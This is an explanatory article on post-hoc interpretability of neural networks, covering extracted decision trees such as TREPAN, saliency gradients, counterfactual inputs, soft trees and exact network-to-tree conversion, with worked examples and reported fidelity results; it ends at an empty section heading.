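# Explaining trained neural networks with decision trees, gradient saliency and adversarial examples

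## Three ways to explain a trained network

Post-hoc explanation means explaining a machine-learning model after training, without changing the model. Researchers apply it mainly to neural networks, which often predict more accurately than simpler models but whose calculations a person cannot follow. The best-known techniques include decision trees that copy a network's behaviour, saliency maps that mark the inputs an output is most sensitive to, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the output wrong.

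People ask for explanations because accuracy on test data doesn't reveal every fault. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. In the records, asthmatic patients had died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that extra care away. Further testing on the same kind of records could not have exposed the problem, because the prediction was right for those records.

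### What a network computes

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that turns an input x into a prediction, given parameters that training has set. In a neural network, the function is a chain of layers of units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for each class. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the classifier outputs yes if the score is positive and no otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the errors on labelled examples,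 and they stay fixed afterward.

Anyone with the weights could redo this arithmetic on a calculator, but there is a lot of it. A network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units each and one output has 1,591 parameters and needs 1,530 multiplications for every prediction. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) judge that even a few dozen units can have too many connections for a person to step through easily. The intermediate results are little help, since each unit combines many inputs into a number that doesn't correspond to any named quantity. Such a network is a black-box model, meaning that a person can observe its output for any input but cannot follow the computation in between.

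Researchers usually contrast neural networks with decision trees. A tree starts with a test on one feature, such as whether blood pressure is above 150, and each outcome leads to another test or to a leaf that holds the output. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) points out that every path from the root to a leaf can be read as an if-then rule, which is why researchers generally consider trees interpretable.

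Lipton offered a stricter standard. He calls a model simulable if a person can take the input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. No type of model passes automatically, not even a tree. A tree with thousands of nodes fails if the person has to understand all of it, but may pass if following one path is enough. Lipton also notes that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

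Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested the definition on 1,000 online participants, who each ran a small decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny ReLU network by hand. Of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and reported a full effort, 717 got the tree's output right and 556 the network's. Guessing would have given about 465 correct answers for each. The participants then saw the same input with one feature slightly changed and had to name the new output without a worksheet for redoing the calculation. This time 719 were right about the tree and 499 about the network, and the network result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some of the network calculations took more than half an hour.

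Part of this gap may come from presentation, since the study showed trees as diagrams and networks as pages of multiplication. The largest networks also required more operations than the other models. But the networks had at most five inputs and three units per hidden layer, far fewer than any network that people would need explained.

Lipton calls this property "simulatability", which Wu and colleagues shorten to "simulability". For him it is a property of the model itself. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) later use the word in a second sense, for how much an explanation helps a person, or a language model standing in for one, to predict a model's outputs. A network can fail Lipton's test completely even when a good explanation lets people predict its outputs.

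### Scope, fidelity and faithfulness

Explanations differ in how much of the model they cover. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when a person can understand its whole logic and all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable when a person can understand only the reasons for a single decision. A bank's complete rules for granting loans would be a global explanation, and its reason for refusing one loan would be a local explanation.

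When the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree, fidelity measures how well it matches the network. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Accuracy instead compares outputs with the truth, so a tree that reproduces the network's mistakes gains fidelity but loses accuracy.

Many explanations make no predictions, so nobody can compute their fidelity directly. Faithfulness is a broader notion, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, and they insist on separating it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer can train an extra network component to write justifications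 like the ones people write, and these will sound right although nothing ties them to the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the output whenever the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. Users' approval is weaker evidence still. In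 the experiments of *Evaluating Explainable AI*, users' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them anticipate the model's outputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must deviate from it on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. They would prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or within a region of inputs. That seems right, but it leaves practitioners without a threshold for sufficient faithfulness, and they present the choice of measure as an open problem.

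### One small network explained three ways

Wu and colleagues list distillation, gradients and adversarial examples among the ways people have tried to understand black-box networks. They give this list as background to their own proposal, which is to train the network from the start so that a small decision tree can describe it. Distillation means training a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a first, the teacher. A decision tree is a convenient student because people can read it.

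These methods answer different questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treat an explanation as the answer to a question. They sorted the common methods by the questions they answer to prepare for interviews with 20 designers of AI products. A tree that approximates the whole model mainly answers "how does it work?" A saliency map answers "why this output?" A slightly altered input that gets a different output answers "why not something else?" and "what would have to change?"

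A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences visible. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers. It works because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Multiplying the result by 4 and subtracting 1 gives a classifier for two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x1, x2) = 4 min(x1, x2) − 1 = 4x1 − 4 ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1

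The classifier outputs yes when f is positive. Suppose a lender grants a loan when the output is yes, where x1 is the applicant's income and x2 is their savings, both rescaled. For an applicant at (0.9, 0.5), x1 − x2 is 0.4, so f = 3.6 − 1.6 − 1 = 1 and the output is yes.

Since f is positive exactly when the smaller input exceeds 0.25, the tree outputs yes if x1 and x2 are both above 0.25, and no otherwise. It has two axis-aligned splits (tests that each compare one feature with one threshold), and its fidelity is 100 percent.

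The input gradient is the rate at which f changes with each input. Near (0.9, 0.5), savings are smaller than income, so f equals 4x2 − 1, which does not depend on income. The gradient is therefore (0, 4), and a saliency map made from it would colour savings and leave income blank.

The nearest input with a different output is (0.9, 0.25), where f is 0 and the loan is refused. Lowering savings by 0.25 is enough to reach it, while flipping the output by lowering income would take a drop of 0.65. The altered input is an adversarial example in the strict sense if the applicant still deserves the loan, because the network has then made an error. Otherwise, it is only a counterfactual explanation that the loan would have been refused if savings had been 0.25.

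All of these statements are true, but someone who saw only the gradient would wrongly conclude that income is irrelevant. It matters because an applicant with an income of 0.25 is refused whatever their savings. The income component of the gradient is zero only while income stays above savings. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. Similarly, between (0.51, 0.5) and (0.49, 0.5) the gradient switches from (0, 4) to (4, 0), although f falls only from 1 to 0.96. Someone who saw only the nearest flipping input to (0.9, 0.5) would also miss the dependence on income, because that input changes only savings. They would need to ask for the more distant flip as well.

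*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that researchers can average most local explanations over many inputs to get a sense of general behaviour. The gradient of f, averaged over all pairs between 0 and 1, is (2, 2), so income now has the same weight as savings. But the function 4 max(x1, x2) − 1, under which anyone with either number above 0.25 gets a loan, has the same average gradient. The average therefore doesn't show whether an applicant needs both numbers to be high enough or only one.

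Trees can mislead too, if the reader sees only the path for one case. Take an applicant at (0.2, 0.1), for whom f is −0.6. A tree that tests income first refuses this applicant at that test, so the path doesn't include savings. The gradient is again (0, 4), which indicates only savings. But an applicant who responded by saving more would still be refused, because with an income of 0.2 the score cannot rise above −0.2. Earning more without saving more fails as well. The nearest yes lies just beyond (0.25, 0.25) and requires a rise in both numbers. The altered input is therefore the most informative local explanation for this applicant, although at (0.9, 0.5) it involved only savings, as the gradient did.

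The full tree avoids that problem and has perfect fidelity, but fidelity depends on which inputs are checked. A cut-down tree that tests only savings agrees with the network on about 81 percent of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every applicant in the lender's files has an income above 0.25, the cut-down tree agrees with the network on all of them, even though it is missing half the rule.

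In a sense, even the exact tree differs from the network, because the network subtracts savings from income and the tree never compares the two. Matching outputs show that the tree captures the network's reasoning only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They describe it as an assumption researchers rely on, and this pair of models is a fair reason to doubt it. The tree is faithful enough for an applicant who wants to know what the decision depends on, but an engineer who wants to know how the network reaches the decision would learn the wrong procedure from it.

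One can find all three explanations by hand for a network this small. For a network with 1,591 parameters, a computer can still calculate the gradient exactly and quickly, but finding a readable tree or a nearby input that flips the network's output generally requires a search. The search may return a tree that fits badly or miss a closer input.

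## TREPAN, a decision tree extracted by questioning the network

TREPAN is an algorithm that searches for a readable decision tree when a network is too large for anyone to work one out by hand. Craven and Shavlik presented it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* at the 1995 NIPS conference on machine learning, whose proceedings appeared in 1996. They wanted to avoid a weakness of ordinary tree-learning algorithms such as C4.5 and CART, which keep dividing a fixed set of examples and so have very few left for choosing the tests near the bottom of a tree. If four tests in a row each halve a set of 303 patients, only about 19 remain for choosing the fifth.

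A trained network removes this limit, because anyone can feed it a new input and record the output. Craven and Shavlik call a network used this way an oracle. TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for any classifier that accepts inputs the user chooses.

### How the tree grows

TREPAN first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's outputs. If the network wrongly classifies a patient as healthy, TREPAN labels that patient healthy, because the tree should copy the network's mistakes too.

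Before choosing a test for a node, TREPAN gathers a minimum number of inputs that reach it, which Craven and Shavlik set at 1,000. If the training data supply fewer, TREPAN generates synthetic inputs to make up the difference. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's marginal distribution, meaning how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. The values must satisfy all the tests on the path from the root to the node. At a node for patients over 60 with high cholesterol, for example, TREPAN draws an age above 60 and a high cholesterol level, and draws all other features, such as blood pressure, from their overall distributions. The network then labels each synthetic input.

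TREPAN starts its search for a test with the single-feature test that best separates the network's classes. It then tries to extend this into an m-of-n test, which is true when at least m of its n conditions hold. For three yes-or-no features a, b and c, the test 2-of-{a, not b, c} is true when at least two of the conditions "a", "not b" and "c" are true. A tree of single-feature tests would need five internal nodes (nodes that hold a test rather than an output) to express the same rule. TREPAN adds one condition at a time and either keeps m the same or raises it by one, so 2-of-{a, b} can become 2-of-{a, b, c} or 3-of-{a, b, c}.

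Most tree-learning algorithms finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node n has the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated fidelity on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that reach the node and still get a different output from the network's. A node with 40 percent of the inputs and 90 percent fidelity scores 0.04. One with 10 percent of the inputs and 50 percent fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

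TREPAN makes a node a leaf if nearly all its inputs belong to one class. In the experiments, the probability that the most common class covered less than 95 percent of those inputs had to be below 5 percent. TREPAN also stops growing the tree when it reaches a maximum number of internal nodes. Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15, the number in a complete tree of depth four, to keep the tree readable even where a larger one would match the network better.

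### Results on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class problems. One was to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients from 13 features. Two came from genetics: recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene (468 examples, 57 features), and recognizing stretches that code for proteins (20,000 examples, 64 features). The last was to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from 15 features of their voting records, after the researchers removed one vote that made the problem too easy. The networks had either no hidden layer or one with at most 40 units. The table gives averages on test examples that were not used to build the networks or the trees, with C4.5 trees learned directly from the data as a baseline.

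| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN internal nodes | C4.5 internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

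On all four problems, the extracted trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the C4.5 trees. The advantage over C4.5 was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. So training a tree on a network's answers can sometimes make it more accurate than training it on the original labels.

The node counts make TREPAN's trees look somewhat simpler than they are, because a single m-of-n test can hold many conditions. If every condition is counted separately, TREPAN's promoter trees have 23.8 conditions on average, against 11.2 for C4.5. Its protein-coding trees still have far fewer than C4.5's, 36 against 155. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

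### The cost of axis-aligned splits

Some networks have no small tree that matches them. An exact tree may be impossible if the network's decision boundary does not run parallel to the axes, as Craven notes in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), the doctoral thesis that develops TREPAN further.

Suppose a network has two inputs, spread evenly over the unit square, and outputs yes when x1 + x2 > 1. Its boundary is the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). A tree with the single test x1 > 0.5 agrees with the network on 75 percent of inputs and disagrees in two triangles with short sides of 0.5. Adding the tests x2 > 0.75 on the left half and x2 > 0.25 on the right half turns the tree's boundary into a staircase. This leaves four triangles of disagreement with short sides of 0.25 and raises agreement to 87.5 percent. Agreement reaches 93.75 percent with 7 internal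 nodes and 96.9 percent with 15, TREPAN's limit.

No axis-aligned tree of these sizes can do better. A tree with k tests has k + 1 leaves, which cut the diagonal into at most k + 1 pieces. The disagreement is smallest, at 1/(2(k + 1)), when the pieces are equal. Halving it takes about twice as many tests, and 99 percent agreement takes 49. A reader of the 15-node tree sees 15 separate thresholds and could easily miss that the network only adds two numbers.

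An m-of-n test avoids the staircase when the rule counts how many conditions hold. The promoter networks gave weight to many of the 57 features, and Craven found that TREPAN trees with a single m-of-n test matched the networks better than much larger trees of single-feature tests. The staircase remains for continuous sums like x1 + x2. Other researchers have used soft trees, whose tests weigh all the features together. Wu and colleagues instead change the network during training so that a small tree fits it.

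### Drawing more realistic inputs

Drawing each feature separately ignores the connections between features and can produce combinations that never occur. The later version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis had this problem on a dataset of faults in local telephone lines, where many features depend on one another. Its trees had a fidelity of 89.3 percent with synthetic inputs and over 95 percent without them. On three of the other five datasets, including heart disease and promoters, the synthetic inputs clearly helped. Ignoring the data and spreading the synthetic inputs uniformly over all possible values lowered fidelity considerably on three datasets, most of all on the telephone data.

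In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) replaced the separate distributions with a single mixture of Gaussians over whole inputs, which describes the training data as several bell-shaped clusters. Features vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters have different centres, so two features that tend to be high together in the data also tend to be high together in the samples.

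To sample inputs for a node, the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster satisfies the tests on the path to that node, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve that the tests allow. Every sample therefore reaches the node. An older method, born-again trees, draws complete inputs and discards those that fail the tests, leaving few samples deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues use ordinary axis-aligned splits rather than m-of-n tests and, like Craven and Shavlik, expand the most promising leaf first.

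They compared how well their trees and ordinary CART trees copied the same models. For classifiers they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which falls with both missed positives and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For neural networks, their trees scored 0.956 to CART's 0.949 on breast cancer data, 0.997 to 0.964 on dermatology data and 0.842 to 0.820 on prostate cancer data. Their method did better in all 12 comparisons, which also covered random forests (large collections of trees that vote), regression problems and controllers. But the gain was sometimes tiny, as with breast cancer, and the datasets were small.

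Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from patient records. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk and those with none of them as high risk. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known link to diabetes. The likely explanation was that patients with these diagnoses had seen a doctor in the past year, who may have recommended preventive measures. As with the pneumonia model, a hospital that relied on the forest could withhold care from people who need it.

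Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in the forest and in the data, not just in the tree. Ranking features by overall influence would not have revealed it, because none of the diagnoses in the branch was among the top 40. But the forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 score of only 0.24 against the true outcomes.

### Whether a second run gives the same tree

Because the sampled inputs are random, two runs on the same model can produce different trees. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, argue that this puts the interpretation in doubt, and that earlier work on distilling models into trees had mostly neglected the problem. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the split chosen from n random inputs converges to the best split as n grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples per node,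 the extracted tree almost certainly gives the same output on nearly all inputs as the greedy tree that unlimited samples would produce.

In practice, convergence can be slow. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared every pair, position by position, counting two nodes as equal only if both the feature and the threshold matched. With 2,000 samples per node, 52 percent of nodes matched, compared with 22 percent for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67 and 25 percent, so a third of the nodes still differed. The measure is strict, since a different test near the root can change everything below it even if the two trees give nearly the same outputs.

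Both sets of proofs assume that a single split is best. The rule x1 + x2 > 1 violates this assumption because x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 are equally good first tests, so chance decides between them no matter how many inputs the algorithm draws. The lending network from the previous section also violates it, since one exact tree tests income first and another tests savings first. An applicant with too little of both would learn from one tree that the problem is income and from the other that it is savings. Bastani and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely in practice, but near-ties, which take many samples to resolve, are probably common where features carry similar information.

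### What fidelity leaves out

Even a stable tree with high fidelity can fail to reproduce the network's errors, which are the cases that matter most. With two classes, a tree and a network disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so we can calculate from Craven and Shavlik's percentages how often the tree copied the network's errors. On promoters, the two disagreed on 14.3 percent of test examples, and the network was 3 percentage points more accurate, so the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7 percent of examples. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent, so the tree reproduced only about 40 percent of its errors. The same calculation gives about 58 percent for protein coding, 83 percent for voting and 90 percent for heart disease. All four figures are lower than the tree's overall fidelity on the same problem.

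*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) compares its own method, which converts a small network exactly into rules, with trees trained on the network's labels using a simplified TREPAN without synthetic inputs. On a dataset about the acceptability of cars, the tree agreed with the network on 95.1 percent of all test cases but on only 38.5 percent of those the network got wrong. The drop was smaller on the three other datasets, the largest being from 98.4 to 87.5 percent. The 38.5 percent figure probably rests on very few cases, since the published fractions fit a total of 13 errors, of which the tree reproduced 5. But agreement was lower on the network's errors in all four datasets, which is a problem for anyone who extracts a tree to find out why a network fails.

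Fidelity can also fall sharply outside the range of data the network was trained on. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict a number, using linear models instead of trees as the copies. Fidelity here means the share of the variation in the network's output that the copy reproduces. For a network that predicted California house prices, trained on the middle 80 percent of the income range, fidelity was about 0.65 within that range but only 0.289 for the lowest-income tenth of the data. An analyst who saw only the first figure would overestimate how closely the copy matches the network in poorer areas.

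In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, on medical insurance costs, the linear copy had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67 percent of the variation in the actual costs. The network explained 87 percent, and a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78 percent. The copy missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part included what made the network more accurate than the direct linear model. TREPAN's trees, by contrast, outperformed trees learned directly from the data, so an analyst cannot tell from high fidelity alone whether a copy has kept the network's advantage. Eshbaugh's result is a reason not to use a copy to learn about insurance costs, though it matters less to someone who only wants to know how the network usually behaves.

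Low fidelity, on the other hand, is sometimes a minor problem. Craven extracted a tree with just four internal nodes from a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-story building. The network decided whether a car should stop at a floor or continue, and the tree made the same choice in 89 to 92 percent of situations, depending on the traffic. The network scored each action by its expected long-run reward, and in most of the cases where the tree chose differently, the two scores were nearly equal. When one action scored clearly higher, the tree almost always chose it too.

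It is hard to tell from agreement whether the tree and the network use the same information. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network by trial and error to operate a simulated power grid with 14 substations. At each step the network chose among 219 ways of switching connections to prevent overloads. They trained a tree with 100 leaves on the network's choices in situations where at least one line was above 85 percent of its capacity. In test states, the tree's choice was the network's first choice 78.3 percent of the time and among the network's top three 99.9 percent of the time.

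These figures are less impressive than they look, because the network used two of the 219 actions far more than any others. Near the top of the tree, one branch with 89.6 percent of the samples leads to one of these two actions. A tree could reach high agreement by learning the network's most common actions while learning little about when the network uses others.

To see which inputs each model relied on, Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured the effect. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar (a connection point within a substation) each piece of equipment was attached to. An operator who read the tree as an account of the network would therefore misunderstand what the network responds to. Shuffling can mislead when features are correlated, as Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge,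 so the difference may be smaller than it appears. Still, the result is evidence that models with matching outputs can rely on different inputs.

The tree also controlled the grid better than the network did, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and still picked some actions at random, whereas the tree always made the same choice in the same state. This difference in performance is a good reason to deploy the tree instead of the network, subject to the safety checks they recommend, but it makes the tree less credible as a description of the network.

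If the aim is to explain the network, an analyst can use the tree to form hypotheses and then test them on the network itself. Bastani and colleagues did this with a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree used the cart's position, although the right action should not depend on it. Position and velocity were highly correlated in the simulation, so the tree might have used position where the controller used velocity. They then ran the controller on sampled inputs to answer the same questions they had studied with the tree, and all the answers matched.

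## Soft and exact trees that copy a network more closely

The tests in TREPAN's trees check single features or count how many such checks succeed, so they can only approximate a boundary like x1 + x2 = 1 with a staircase of thresholds. A test on a weighted sum of the features can match this boundary exactly. Researchers have used such tests in soft trees, trained on a network's outputs, and in exact trees, calculated from its weights.

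### How a soft tree decides

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave each internal node i a bias b_i and a set of weights w_i, one for each input feature, which they call a filter. An input x takes the right-hand branch with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The constant β controls how decisive the node is. If the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.5, the probability is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 10. A node with weights (1, 1) and bias −1 favours the right-hand branch exactly when x1 + x2 > 1, the rule that axis-aligned trees could only approximate.

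The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it. Each leaf holds one distribution over the classes for all inputs, such as 90 percent for the digit 3 and 10 percent for 8. The tree's output is the distribution at the most probable leaf. Averaging the distributions at all the leaves, weighted by the leaves' probabilities, was marginally more accurate, but explaining the output would then involve every filter in the tree.

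Ordinary tree-learning algorithms choose one test at a time. A soft tree's probabilities change smoothly with its weights, so Frosst and Hinton could fix the tree's size in advance and adjust all its filters and leaves together by gradient descent, as in neural network training. For each example, the loss uses cross-entropy to compare each leaf's distribution with the target distribution, and weights each leaf by the probability that the example reaches it. Cross-entropy is low when the leaf gives the correct class a high probability. Training therefore makes examples more likely to reach leaves that predict their targets well, and adjusts each leaf's distribution to fit the examples that reach it.

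Some nodes got stuck early in training because they sent nearly every input the same way, which left almost no gradient to correct them. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits:

C = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)]

Here α_i is the average probability of going right at node i, with each input weighted by its probability of reaching that node, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A node's term is lowest, at 0.69λ, for an even split and rises to 2.3λ if 99 percent of the inputs go one way. Even splits are less suitable near the bottom of the tree, where a node may have to separate a common class from a rare one. The trees were more accurate when the penalty halved with each level down the tree.

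Frosst and Hinton distilled a network into the tree by training the tree on targets that mix the true labels with the network's predicted probabilities. For an image of a 3, the label contains only the correct class, but the network might give 8 a probability of 10 percent. The mixed target therefore also indicates that this 3 resembles an 8.

### Accuracy with and without a teacher

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), numerical measurements of printed capital letters (Letter), and board positions from the game Connect4, where the task is to predict the game's result. The teacher for Letter was an ensemble of several networks whose predictions were combined.

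| Dataset | Tree depth | Tree trained on labels only | Tree trained with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation improved the tree every time. It closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter.

Frosst and Hinton report these accuracies but not fidelity, though the accuracies set limits on it. On MNIST, the network was wrong on 0.79 percent of test images and the tree on 3.24 percent. They therefore disagree on at least 2.45 percent of the images (the difference) and at most 4.03 percent (the sum), which puts the tree's fidelity between about 96 and 97.5 percent. The same calculation for Letter gives a range of 76.9 to 85.1 percent, so the tree disagrees with the network on at least one letter in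 seven. Neither range shows whether the tree repeats any of the network's mistakes.

Frosst and Hinton propose to use the tree in place of the network, so low fidelity is not a failure by their own standard. They describe the tree as mimicking the network's outputs but say it "works in a completely different way". The filters on a path explain the tree's decision faithfully, since the tree computes its output from them. They explain the network's decision only so far as the two models agree, and even then they don't show how the network reached it. In the Connect4 tree, for example, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton conclude that the game has two distinct subtypes. That may be right, but the filter is not evidence that the network draws the same distinction.

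### How much a person has to read

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so every filter has 784 weights. One digit's path through a tree of depth 8 passes through eight filters, or 6,272 weights, while the earlier network with two hidden layers of 30 units needed only 1,530 multiplications. The whole tree has 255 filters with nearly 200,000 weights. By Lipton's standard, neither the tree nor a single path is simulable.

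Counting weights somewhat overstates how hard a soft tree is to understand, because a person can look at a filter as a picture. In a smaller MNIST tree of depth 4, one node only has to tell 3 from 8, and it is easy to see that its filter responds to ink in the two places where extra strokes would close the 3 into an 8. But the node adds up all 784 products of pixel and weight, and many faint weights elsewhere can outweigh those two areas. Filters for the Letter data can't be read this way, because its measurements don't form a picture. Frosst and Hinton say that they concentrated on spatial data so that they could visualize the filters, and they did not test whether people could predict the tree's outputs from them.

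A larger copy doesn't always match the network more closely. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a single decision tree and a random forest of 100 trees to copy their power-grid network. The forest had 190,628 nodes and agreed with the network in only 63.3 percent of test states, while the single tree had 199 nodes and agreed in 78.3 percent. They had drawn the training labels at random from the network's action probabilities, and they suspect that the forest blended the resulting inconsistent labels. A tree calculated directly from the network's weights doesn't depend on sampled labels.

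### Converting a network exactly

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so the score is a linear function of the inputs. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions with one linear function in each.

The lending network from earlier, f = 4x1 − 4 ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1, has a single ReLU, which is on when income x1 exceeds savings x2. When it is on, f = 4x2 − 1, and otherwise f = 4x1 − 1. The converted tree first tests whether x1 − x2 > 0 and then whether the smaller of the two exceeds 0.25. It grants the same loans as the axis-aligned tree, but it also compares income with savings, as the network does, so an engineer could learn the network's actual procedure from it.

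*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that converts larger networks into decision trees. Each unit in the first hidden layer becomes a test of whether its weighted sum of the inputs, plus its bias, is positive. The results of these tests determine which linear function the first layer computes. RENTT substitutes that function into the second layer, so each second-layer unit also becomes a weighted sum of the original inputs, with different weights on different branches. The tree has one level for each hidden unit, and each leaf holds a linear function for the output.

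Each level of the tree can double the number of branches. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 activation patterns (combinations of units that are on and off), and the network with two layers of 30 ReLUs each has up to 2^60, which is more than 10^18.

Many of these patterns can never occur if there are few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches between off and on across a straight line in the plane. The k-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so it passes through at most k regions and splits each of them. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, each with one pattern. With 10 inputs, the limit for the same layer is 616,666, and with 20 or more, all 1,048,576 patterns are possible.

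In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) keep the tree smaller by adding a test only if some inputs that reach the node would pass it and others would fail. The number of nodes then grows polynomially with the width of the largest hidden layer, whereas earlier exact methods had an exponential worst case. They used the trees for formal verification, proving mathematically that a controller meets a requirement. Verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network in one simulated control task and twice as fast in another. The network still controls the running system, and no person has to read the tree.

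### The size of RENTT's trees

RENTT prunes more branches, keeping only those that examples in the dataset reach. Monke and colleagues converted eight networks with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units, which allow up to 4,096 activation patterns. The trees had 39 to 398 nodes. A ninth network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, predicted the type of forest on a plot of land from 54 features. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for every example in the dataset. Each tree matched its network's accuracy or error.

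Because of this pruning, the tree is exact only for inputs that switch on a combination of units found in the data. A new input can switch on a different combination, and the tree then has no branch for it. Monke and colleagues point out that the missing branch can be added later, but only by someone who still has the original network. They could have removed only the branches that no input can reach, but that would have taken much more time and memory.

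Even the smallest of these trees is larger than its task requires. The tree with 39 nodes came from a network trained to compute absolute value, which takes only one test, x > 0, and two leaves. Another network learned a weighted sum of three features, and its tree had 48 nodes. An exact tree reproduces the network's redundant steps along with the useful ones, which helps someone studying the network itself but hinders someone who wants the simplest description of what it does.

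The individual tests are also hard to read, because each can involve every feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes simplicity as the usual practical proxy for transparency, since a model is easier to inspect if it is compact, uses few features and has few interactions between them. The forest tree meets none of these criteria. Monke and colleagues consider their trees too complex to understand.

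### Exact attributions and what they leave out

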